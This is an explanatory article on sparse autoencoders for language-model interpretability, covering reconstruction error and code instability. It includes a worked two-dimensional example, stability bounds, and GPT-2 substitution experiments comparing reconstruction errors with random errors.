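# Reconstruction error and instability in sparse codes of dense vectors

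## What a sparse code is and how it can fail

A sparse code describes a long list of numbers as a weighted sum of a few items from a large, fixed collection. Vision researchers applied sparse codes to photographs in the 1990s. Since about 2023 they have been a standard tool for studying the insides of language models, because a model's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a code with a few dozen labelled entries looks much more like an explanation. Sparse codes are limited because the weighted sum misses part of the original list and because two almost identical lists can receive quite different codes.

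### Dense vectors and directions

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the model computes its prediction of the next token from the final vector. The vector is dense because nearly all of its numbers are non-zero. A text embedding is also a dense vector, but it represents a whole passage. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for instance, starts from embeddings of the abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers.

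A single coordinate of a dense vector usually doesn't stand for one property, such as legal language or sarcasm. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer (the block of hidden units inside a transformer layer). One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

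Researchers now dispute how unreadable neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned dictionaries that had replaced them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic mixed neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in a current model have either one role or one dominant role. But this evidence concerns the hidden units of MLP layers. It may not hold for the coordinates of the residual stream or of a text embedding, and researchers train many sparse codes on those vectors.

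The alternative to reading coordinates is to read directions. The linear representation hypothesis, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines it, holds that a language model encodes high-level concepts as linear directions in the space of its activations. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the usual illustration: the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" comes out close to "king" minus "queen", so the difference behaves like a direction for gender. Work on sparse codes needs a stronger version, in which the whole vector is a sum of such directions. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write it as

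$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the dense vector, $b$ a constant offset, $d_i$ a direction and $f_i$ the strength with which that direction is present. For any one token, all but a few of the $f_i$ are zero.

The claim that a vector is a sum of directions is one of several called the linear representation hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish it from the claim that a simple linear classifier can detect a property in a vector, and from the claim that some relations are constant offsets. They also point out that a feature, meaning a property that the model represents, need not be a single direction. In some models, the days of the week and the months each form a circle, which takes up a plane. A dictionary of single directions would have to cover each circle in pieces.

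Under the hypothesis, there are far more directions than coordinates, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. In a plane, for example, at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other. The overlap of two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. With more unknown weights than coordinates, infinitely many weightings also give the same vector. Finding the right one is feasible only if nearly all the weights are required to be zero. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, as Bricken and colleagues note, so practical methods approximate the solution.

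### The objective and the autoencoder

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned that demand into an optimisation problem for small patches of natural photographs. In current notation, with the dictionary vectors as the columns of a matrix $D$ and the weights in a list $z$, the most common form is

$$\min_{z}\; \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

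The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Olshausen and Field tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results. Their procedure solves for the weights of each image separately, then adjusts the dictionary slightly, and repeats this over many thousands of images. They allowed dictionary vectors to overlap, and noted that the penalty then selects the ones that describe the image most effectively.

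The absolute value pulls coefficients toward zero, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose $x$ is exactly $a$ times one dictionary vector $d$ of length 1. The objective becomes $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, and its minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$ (for $a$ above $\lambda/2$). The code is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, even though $z = a$ would reconstruct $x$ exactly.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the search for weights with a single calculation. It is a network with one hidden layer, trained to turn dense vectors into sparse codes and back:

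$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder on the left computes a score for each latent, or coordinate of the code. The score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ plus a constant. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. The decoder on the right multiplies each remaining score by its dictionary vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Bricken and colleagues used 4,096 latents for 512 neurons in the run they examined most closely, and up to 131,072 in others. They preferred this encoder, which takes little compute, to stronger search methods partly because a strong method might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot use.

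SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$. Here are five invented scores under the three common choices.

| Latent | Score | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU keeps every positive score, regardless of size, so sparsity has to come from the penalty during training. That penalty also causes shrinkage.

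TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores, which sets the number of active latents exactly, but the lowest score it keeps varies from one input to the next. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it for language models because it makes the penalty unnecessary, so the training loss is only the squared error.

JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent during training. The threshold controls how strong the evidence for a latent must be, and the number of active latents can vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* to fix a defect of ReLU. If a latent's score is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, a ReLU encoder can suppress those false alarms only by lowering the constant in the score, which also lowers the weight when the feature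 is present. A separate threshold removes the false alarms without lowering that weight. The loss in *Jumping Ahead* penalises the number of active latents rather than the sum of their weights. Moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change this number, so ordinary gradients don't show how to adjust the threshold. The researchers instead estimate the slope of the average loss from scores close to the threshold.

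### Measuring a code

The reconstruction error is the original vector minus the rebuilt one, $e = x - \hat{x}$. To compare autoencoders, researchers average its squared length over many inputs and divide by the error of a trivial guess, the mean vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{fraction of variance unexplained} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}.$$

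An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the code does no better than the mean. Some papers report the complement, the fraction of variance explained. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this fraction but warns that it measures only how closely the vectors match, not how the error affects the language model's later computation. A small error in a direction the model relies on can affect that computation more than a large error elsewhere.

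A low reconstruction error does not show that a code is meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents of which only one is active at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for each direction in the space, but it would reveal no structure.

L0 is the number of active latents per input. For TopK it equals $k$, while for ReLU and JumpReLU people quote an average. The active set is the list of which latents those are, $A(x) = \{i : z_i > 0\}$. To compare the active sets of two inputs, Bolik and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either:

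$$J(x, x') = \frac{|A(x) \cap A(x')|}{|A(x) \cup A(x')|}.$$

Jaccard overlap runs from 0 to 1 and can be lower than expected. Two codes with 32 active latents each that share 24 of them, or 75%, have an overlap of 24/40, or 0.6. The measure also ignores the weights, so a latent that barely clears its threshold counts as much as the strongest one in the code. A low value can therefore come from changes among weak latents, so it helps to check which latents changed before interpreting it. The choice of $\sigma$ also affects how the active set can change. As *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, TopK fixes the number of active latents, so any change in its active set swaps some latents for others, whereas noise can also change how many latents are active in a JumpReLU code.

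### Reading a code as an explanation

A latent starts out as a number with an index. To name it, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which the latent is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of the resulting labels, such as "Climate change or global warming" for a latent trained on news headlines. Another latent, labeled "Byzantine Empire", is active on passages about Constantinople and on French and Spanish mentions of the eastern emperor.

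To use the code as an explanation, one lists a new vector's active latents and treats their labels as the contents of the vector or as the reasons for what the model does next. Bolik and colleagues call the simplest version of this reading a bag of features, in which the vector contains several concepts in no particular order. But a latent is only a candidate for a feature of the model, and its label is a hypothesis about the latent. Beyond a plausible label, Bricken and colleagues wanted the latent's effects on later computation to fit its description, and the latents together to account for a significant part of what the layer does. Even so, they stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

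Reconstruction error makes the explanation incomplete, because the labels describe $\hat{x}$ while the model computes with $x$. The difference between them has no latent and so no label, and a reader can't tell from the labels whether it is noise or something important. Longer or better training does not eliminate the error, because sparsity trades off against accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that for a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents typically means a worse reconstruction.

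Instability makes the explanation arbitrary. Two nearly identical vectors can have substantially different active sets, because a small shift in the scores can swap one latent for another whose dictionary vector overlaps with it. A reader would then explain practically the same model state in two different ways, even though both reconstructions may be excellent. In the limiting case from Gao and colleagues, the error is zero, but almost any small change to the vector replaces the entire active set. A code that is always empty never changes, but it explains nothing. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to stability, and vice versa.

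The word "instability" has more than one meaning in this literature. Here it refers to how a code responds to a small change in the input while the dictionary stays fixed. It can also refer to seed dependence, in which the input stays fixed but the dictionary changes. If the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, the same vector may receive different codes. Yao and colleagues explain why some freedom of this kind exists. Mixing the dictionary vectors with any invertible matrix, and applying the inverse to the weights, leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Sparsity rules out most such mixtures, since the mixed weights would no longer be mostly zero, but it does not in general determine a single dictionary.

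In the remaining case, the dictionary and the code stay the same but the label changes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons that a neuron's explanation changed with the dataset its examples came from. Latents get their labels from examples too. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still earned a high score, because the scoring method rewarded a label for covering the unit's activations and hardly penalized it for covering too much else. Choosing test sentences more carefully would correct that label, but it would not fix a code whose active latents change when the vector barely changes.

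## A worked example: two nearly identical vectors and two dictionary vectors

A calculation small enough to do by hand shows both reconstruction error and instability. The dense vectors have two coordinates. The dictionary has two vectors of length 1, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Their overlap is 0.8, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, also have length 1 and lie between the dictionary vectors, at 18 and 19 degrees from $d_1$. The inputs are 0.017 apart.

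### One active entry

Suppose first that a code may have only one non-zero entry. The best weight on a dictionary vector $d$ of length 1 is the inner product $x \cdot d$, which leaves a squared error of $1 - (x \cdot d)^2$. The best code therefore uses whichever dictionary vector has the larger inner product with the input. For $x$, the inner products are 0.951 with $d_1$ and 0.946 with $d_2$, so the code uses $d_1$. For $x'$, they are 0.946 and 0.952, so the code uses $d_2$. The code switches from one to the other at 18.4 degrees, halfway between the dictionary vectors.

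| | For $x$ (18°) | For $x'$ (19°) | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.951, 0.309) | (0.946, 0.326) | 0.017 | 0.9998 |
| Reconstruction | (0.951, 0) | (0.761, 0.571) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Code | (0.951, 0) | (0, 0.952) | 1.35 | 0 |
| Error | (0, 0.309) | (0.184, −0.245) | 0.58 | −0.80 |

The codes are 77 times as far apart as the inputs, and they share no active entry.

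Each error has a length of about 0.31, so its squared length is a little under 10% of the input's. That is an ordinary fraction. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured fractions of variance unexplained from 0.06 to 0.17 for public TopK autoencoders on three small language models. The switch also can't be seen in the error's length. As the input turns from 18 to 19 degrees, the length rises continuously from 0.309 to 0.316 and falls back to 0.307, while the code changes completely.

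### Two active entries

With two nonzero entries allowed, the codes (0.539, 0.515) for $x$ and (0.511, 0.543) for $x'$ reconstruct both inputs with zero error. The codes are now 0.039 apart, 2.24 times the distance between the inputs, and their cosine similarity is 0.9986.

The factor 2.24 comes from the overlap between $d_1$ and $d_2$. Because they point in similar directions, raising one weight and lowering the other barely changes the sum, so a small change in the sum can require a large change in the weights. The smallest singular value of a set of dictionary vectors, $\sigma$, measures this effect as the length of the shortest weighted sum that a weight vector of length 1 can produce. For two vectors of length 1 with overlap $c \ge 0$, $\sigma = \sqrt{1-c}$. Here $\sigma = \sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$, and $1/\sigma = 2.24$. The two inputs differ in almost exactly the direction that requires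 the largest change in the weights, so the stretch is close to the largest this pair can produce.

The second entry has a price, of course. Two weights for a vector with two coordinates is not a sparse code at all.

### The inequality

A short derivation connects the two failures. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the codes of $x$ and $x'$, and $e$ and $e'$ their reconstruction errors. The reconstructions are $x - e$ and $x' - e'$, and any constant offset cancels when one subtracts them:

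$$D(z - z') = (x - x') - e + e'.$$

The right-hand side is no longer than the three lengths added together. The left-hand side involves only dictionary vectors that are active in at least one of the codes, so its length is at least $\sigma \lVert z - z' \rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of those vectors. Hence

$$\lVert z - z' \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert + \lVert e \rVert + \lVert e' \rVert}{\sigma}.$$

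*On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) proves the bound when one vector has an exact sparse code and the other is a noisy copy of that vector. Allowing an error in both codes only adds a term. For the one-entry codes above, the right-hand side is $(0.017 + 0.309 + 0.307)/0.447 = 1.42$, and the actual gap is 1.35. The bound is slightly larger than the gap because the two errors don't point in exactly opposite directions.

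If both errors are zero and $\sigma$ is positive, the gap between the codes shrinks to nothing as the inputs approach each other, so a jump is impossible. Errors add an amount that doesn't shrink. They leave room for a switch, and overlap magnifies that room by making $\sigma$ small. Repeating the one-entry calculation with other pairs of dictionary vectors, for two inputs just on either side of the changeover, gives:

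| Overlap | Error as share of squared length | $\sigma$ | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.98 | 1% | 0.14 | 1.41 |

The code still jumps when the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, because a single entry leaves half of the input unexplained. At an overlap of 0.98, the code accounts for 99% of the input's squared length and jumps further than in the other two rows. So an autoencoder with a very low reconstruction error can still be unstable wherever it has near-duplicate dictionary vectors.

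### Encoders that jump and encoders that stretch

The inequality only sets an upper limit. How close a code comes to that limit depends on how the encoder chooses its active set.

The code found by an exact search for the best $k$ entries can jump, as the example with $k = 1$ showed, and so can TopK's. If its scores are the inner products with the dictionary vectors, TopK with $k = 1$ returns the codes in the first table. A real autoencoder learns its scoring weights separately, so its scores need not equal these inner products. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.95 on both latents also returns those codes, but its code is briefly empty between them. At 18.4 degrees both scores are 0.949, just below the threshold, so JumpReLU keeps no entries, whereas TopK would still keep one.

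The size of the jump depends on the cutoff, the lowest score that TopK keeps. In a swap, one weight drops from about the cutoff to zero and another rises from zero to about the cutoff, so the code moves by roughly $\sqrt{2}$ times the cutoff. A latent's score must move some distance before the selection changes, and Li calls that distance the latent's margin. At 18 degrees the second latent is 0.005 short of entering, and a one-degree turn brings it in. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) sorts the active latents of real autoencoders by a margin of this kind.

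Li measured the size of this effect by setting one active latent to zero in an autoencoder at one layer of a language model and recording how the code changed in another autoencoder at the next layer. For latents that entered or left a TopK code, the weight typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as the score. These latents accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code, averaged over the cases in which the active set changed. But a single swap changes the code less than the two-vector example suggests. With $k = 1$, the cutoff is the largest score. In Li's public TopK autoencoders, which keep 16 or 32 latents, the cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the largest score, so one swap there replaces one weak entry with another. A large change in such a code requires many swaps or a swap high in the ranking.

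A ReLU encoder's code changes continuously with the input. The active set can change, but a latent's weight is zero at the point where it enters or leaves. For example, a ReLU encoder with suitable weights can compute the two-entry code above. As the input turns toward $d_1$, the weight on $d_2$ falls steadily to zero and stays there. In the one pair of ReLU autoencoders in Li's comparison, setting a latent to zero moved at least one other latent across zero in 69% of cases. The latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change in the code.

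A map that only stretches is called Lipschitz, meaning that its output moves at most $L$ times as far as its input, for some fixed $L$. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) uses this property to analyze what happens to a trained autoencoder when someone deletes part of the language model's weights, which shifts each dense vector by some $\delta$. If the map from $x$ to its reconstruction is Lipschitz, the length of the error grows by at most $(1 + L)\lVert\delta\rVert$. This assumption holds for ReLU autoencoders but fails for TopK and JumpReLU ones, including the public JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 on which the paper's main experiments rely.

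Coding with the L1 penalty (the sum of absolute weights in the objective of the previous section) also stretches the difference between the inputs, provided the minimum is unique. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the codes in the example are (0.483, 0.459) and (0.456, 0.487). The penalty shrinks every weight in the exact two-entry codes by the same 0.056, so the codes are still 0.039 apart. Each has a reconstruction error of length 0.105, so the inequality would permit a gap of 0.51. The actual gap is much smaller because the error is almost the same for both inputs.

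*Lipschitz continuity of solution multifunctions of extended $\ell_1$ regularization problems* (Meng, Wu and Yang, 2024) proves the general statement that if the dictionary vectors span the whole space, the set of optimal L1 codes changes in a Lipschitz way with the input. Where the optimal code is unique, the code itself also changes in a Lipschitz way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) calls the L1 map "discontinuous", but its formula supports a weaker claim. In that formula, the map's sensitivity grows without limit as the active dictionary vectors overlap more, but stays finite as long as those vectors are linearly independent. The map is more accurately described as very steep, which may be enough to cause problems for a shallow encoder that has to imitate it.

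Their remedy adds a second penalty, on the squared weights. In the two-vector example, a squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 lowers the stretch from 2.24 to 1.49. The plain form of this penalty shrinks the weights further, which adds reconstruction error, so they combine it with an L1 penalty that penalizes frequently active latents less.

The L1 code is usually unique, but not always. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2018) cites Tibshirani's result that the solution is unique with probability 1 when the dictionary's entries come from a continuous probability distribution. But training doesn't draw a dictionary at random. If it produces the same vector twice, any split of the weight between the two copies has the same error and penalty, and a solver may split it one way for $x$ and another for $x'$. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) gives the condition that rules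 this out for almost every input: the dictionary vectors that reach the largest possible inner product with the error must be linearly independent.

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, assume uniqueness and give two conditions for an L1 code to withstand small changes in the input. Small groups of dictionary vectors must be nearly perpendicular, and most of the inactive dictionary vectors must be well short of entering the code. The second condition is called an "encoder gap" and is the L1 counterpart of Li's margin. Their guarantee on how well a classifier trained on such codes generalizes to new data requires a gap more than twice as large as the change in the input. The handwritten digits case covers how the overlaps among active vectors determine the exact stretch of an L1 code.

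### When an exact code is unique

Even when the reconstruction error is zero, a vector can have more than one sparse code. If we add a third dictionary vector, $d_3 = (0, 1)$, then $x$ equals both $0.539\,d_1 + 0.515\,d_2$ and $0.951\,d_1 + 0.309\,d_3$. Both codes are exact and have two nonzero entries. The inequality does not help here, because three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent and $\sigma$ is therefore zero.

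In general, if two different codes with at most $k$ entries give the same vector, their difference is a weighted sum of at most $2k$ dictionary vectors that comes to zero. So a code is unique whenever every set of $2k$ dictionary vectors is linearly independent. Nobody can check every such set in a dictionary with thousands of vectors, but the largest overlap $M$ between any two of them gives a shortcut. For any $2k$ of the vectors, $\sigma^2$ is at least $1 - (2k-1)M$, and this is positive when

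$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{M}\right).$$

This is the classical uniqueness condition. It also guarantees that the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute weights is the sparsest one, as Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten recount.

With $M = 0.8$ the condition is $k < 1.125$, so it covers only one-entry codes. In the original example, with two dictionary vectors, the one-entry codes satisfied the condition but still jumped, because the condition concerns vectors with an exact sparse code and neither input had one. The two-entry codes were unique even though they violated the condition, because two vectors that point in different directions are always linearly independent.

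For realistic sizes the condition is very strict. Take 16,384 dictionary vectors in 2,304 dimensions, a size in use for Gemma 2 2B. The matrix of all their inner products has ones on its diagonal and at most 2,304 non-zero eigenvalues, which forces the sum of its squared entries to be at least $16{,}384^2/2{,}304$. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives the Welch bound, for $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions:

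$$M \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{14{,}080}{2{,}304 \times 16{,}383}} \approx 0.0193.$$

Even the best possible dictionary of this size therefore guarantees uniqueness only up to $k = 26$. A learned dictionary will do worse. If any two of the 16,384 dictionary vectors have an overlap of 0.5, the guarantee drops to $k = 1$.

The overlap condition gives only a worst-case guarantee, so a code with more entries than it allows may still be unique and stable. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten give an example with 1,000 dictionary vectors in 500 dimensions, made from two sets of perpendicular vectors, in which any 500 of the 1,000 are linearly independent. The overlap condition covers codes with up to 11 entries, but every code with up to 250 entries is unique. They prove that all of these codes are also stable, meaning that the change in the code is at most proportional to the noise plus the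 allowed error. However, the constant of proportionality is $1/\sigma$, which can be very large.

Two other papers loosen the condition. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) studies greedy search, which adds one dictionary vector at a time. If the weights fall off steeply from the largest to the smallest, its condition approaches $k < 1/M$, which would raise the limit from 26 to 51. *A Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Recovery Stability of Dantzig Selector and LASSO* (Zhao and Li, 2016) proves that L1 methods are stable under an assumption weaker than any limit on overlap.

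In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that fixing the dictionary is not enough. For at least one dictionary, every accurate, continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative with different active sets. They then propose a more practical condition. For any two codes that actually occur, the dictionary vectors active in one or both must be nearly perpendicular to each other. If two autoencoders meet this condition and have low error, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, up to the order and signs of the latents. As in the inequality, the permitted difference goes to zero with the error.

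Nelson and colleagues also directly tested codes far beyond the classical limit. They generated synthetic data from 4,096 random dictionary vectors in 768 dimensions with 40 active entries, where even an ideal dictionary would guarantee uniqueness only up to 15. Pairs of separately trained autoencoders with a five-step encoder reached a Jaccard overlap of 0.997. On real activations from the language model Pythia-160M, with the same dimensions and number of active entries, the same design reached only 0.375. The classical condition fails in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. They suspect the difference comes from optimisation during training.

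### Readouts and similarity scores

Many uses of a code never look at the active set. They apply a linear readout, a fixed weighted sum of coordinates such as a classifier's score. For a readout with weights $w$,

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot x - w \cdot e,$$

so the reconstruction error enters as noise of size $|w \cdot e|$, which is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert e \rVert$. In the one-entry example, let the readout be the second coordinate. On the inputs it gives 0.309 and 0.326, and on the reconstructions 0 and 0.571. A difference of 0.017 has become one of 0.571.

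In high dimensions, the noise depends heavily on the error's direction. It is largest when the error lines up with the readout. If the error pointed in a uniformly random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the noise would typically be about 1/48 of that maximum, since $\sqrt{2{,}304} = 48$.

Similarity scores suffer twice, once from the error and once from the overlap. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *No More K-means*, work this out for a search engine that compares the sparse codes of tokens instead of their dense vectors. For two dense vectors $x$ and $y$ of length at most $B$, with codes $z_x$ and $z_y$ and errors of length at most $\varepsilon$, they prove

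$$\left| x \cdot y - z_x \cdot z_y \right| \;\le\; 2B\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2 + \delta\, \lVert z_x \rVert \lVert z_y \rVert .$$

The first two terms limit the change from the dense vectors to the reconstructions. The last term limits the change from the reconstructions to the codes and contains $\delta$, which measures how far the dictionary vectors active in either code are from being perpendicular. For two vectors, $\delta$ is their overlap, which is 0.8 in the example.

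The two inputs have an inner product of 0.9998. The inner product of their one-entry reconstructions is 0.724, which is below their cosine similarity of 0.80 because the reconstructions have lengths below 1. The inner product of the codes is 0. Reconstruction error therefore accounts for 0.276 of the loss, well under its bound of 0.71, and the overlap between the dictionary vectors accounts for the other 0.724, which equals its bound. With two active entries, there is no reconstruction error, but the inner product of the codes is only 0.555, so the whole loss comes from the overlap. In this case, dividing by the lengths of the codes recovers most of that loss and gives the cosine similarity of 0.9986 reported earlier.

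The search engine matches each query token with the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarities, so the total over $N$ query tokens can be off by up to $N$ times the bound for a single pair. This limit on the total error is loose, and good search results don't depend on it. Guo and colleagues use 16,384 latents for 768 coordinates, with 32 active, while an ideal dictionary of that size would guarantee uniqueness only up to 14 active latents. Their token-level system still had a higher average ranking score than the dense methods they compared it with, 52.9 against 49.6 for the best of them. Search results can be good without accurate similarity values as long as the documents are in the right order, and their training rewards codes that put relevant documents first.

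## Putting the reconstruction back into GPT-2

Researchers measure how a reconstruction error affects a language model by replacing the original vector with its reconstruction in the running model and seeing how the predictions change. Wes Gurnee did this with GPT-2 small in March 2024 and found that autoencoder errors changed the predictions several times more than random errors of the same length. Much of that gap later turned out to depend on the choice of random errors.

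### The substitution test

The test takes two runs over the same text. The first run is ordinary and gives, at each position, a probability distribution $P$ over the next token. In the second run, the researcher intercepts the activation $x$ at one layer and passes on its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead, usually at every position. The remaining layers run unchanged and give a distribution $Q$. Two numbers summarise the difference:

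$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}, \qquad \Delta\text{CE} = \log P(t^*) - \log Q(t^*).$$

The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible tokens $t$. The change in cross-entropy loss, $\Delta\text{CE}$, depends only on the probability of $t^*$, the token that comes next in the text. Researchers average both over many positions.

The loss and the KL divergence can give different results. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution swaps the probabilities of those two. The loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42. Gurnee preferred KL for this reason. The argument for the loss is that shifts among wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation.

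Substituting a reconstruction can even lower the loss. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss 0.20 below that of the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 64 active latents. For each token, the method substitutes the reconstruction at the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the true next token. As the paper points out, the reconstructed vector depends only on the preceding text. But the choice of layer depends on the true next token, and some of the gain may come from that. A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss is also a departure from the original model.

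### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee tested public autoencoders for GPT-2 small's residual stream on about 2 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 32 latents for each of the 768 coordinates. For each activation $x$, he compared the effect of substituting the reconstruction with that of substituting a random vector at the same distance from $x$. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstruction, depending on the layer, and the increase in loss was 2 to 4 times as high, so the damage depends on more than the length of the error. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the reconstruction, so the difference did not come from a few disastrous tokens.

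Shrinkage was one possible cause, because these autoencoders use an L1 penalty and their reconstructions are too short. To test this, Gurnee scaled the original activation down to the length of its reconstruction, and the KL divergence was almost zero. Scaling the reconstruction up to the original length made the KL slightly worse. So the damage comes from the reconstruction's direction, not its length. Shrinkage could still contribute, since a penalty that shrinks some latents more than others also changes the direction.

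Another possible explanation was that reconstruction errors at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and add up, whereas the random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, token 32, in 16,000 contexts and measured the KL divergence there and at the following tokens. The reconstruction still raised the KL divergence more than twice as much as the random error did at that token and, in every layer but the last, at the next one.

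For autoencoders trained on the outputs of the attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Replacing those outputs changes one layer's contribution, while replacing the residual stream changes the sum of everything the model has computed so far.

The damage also varies a lot from token to token, which the averages don't show. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original vector. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more.

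### Why the errors might be worse than random

Perhaps the autoencoder leaves out whole features because it can use only a limited number of active latents. Losing one feature entirely may hurt the model more than a little noise on all of them. Position in the text may be one of the features it drops. GPT-2 small's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so encoding the exact position could take about 20 active latents, leaving fewer to encode the words.

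The comparison may also have been unfair, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. If they occupied only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignored the rest, a random error would have half of its squared length in directions that make no difference. GPT-2's activations are even less evenly spread. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97% of the variance in its middle layer lies along a single direction, because a few coordinates take extremely large values, called massive activations, at a few token positions. A random error in 768 dimensions would have on average only 0.13% of its squared length along that direction.

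Another explanation, more favorable to the autoencoder, is that its errors fall on directions that later layers use. Those layers respond to inner products between the activation and certain directions, and they may suppress small values as noise. A random error changes every inner product only slightly, so the suppression may remove its effect. An autoencoder's error could instead consist largely of wrong weights on a few dictionary vectors. If the model uses those vectors, the error changes a few inner products a lot. The high KL would then be a sign that the dictionary is good. But if this explanation were right, nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than a random vector, and Gurnee found many that didn't.

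### More realistic random errors

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the unfair-baseline explanation by drawing random errors that resemble real variation between activations.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had earlier moved each activation toward another one, either real or drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. The direction of this move is $x_{\text{target}} - x$, which contains $-x$. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from removing the original activation, which an autoencoder's error doesn't necessarily do. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, and scaled it to the length of the autoencoder's error. If activations are sums of feature directions plus a constant offset, the offset cancels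 and this difference is a combination of features. They made one version from Gaussian samples and one from real activations.

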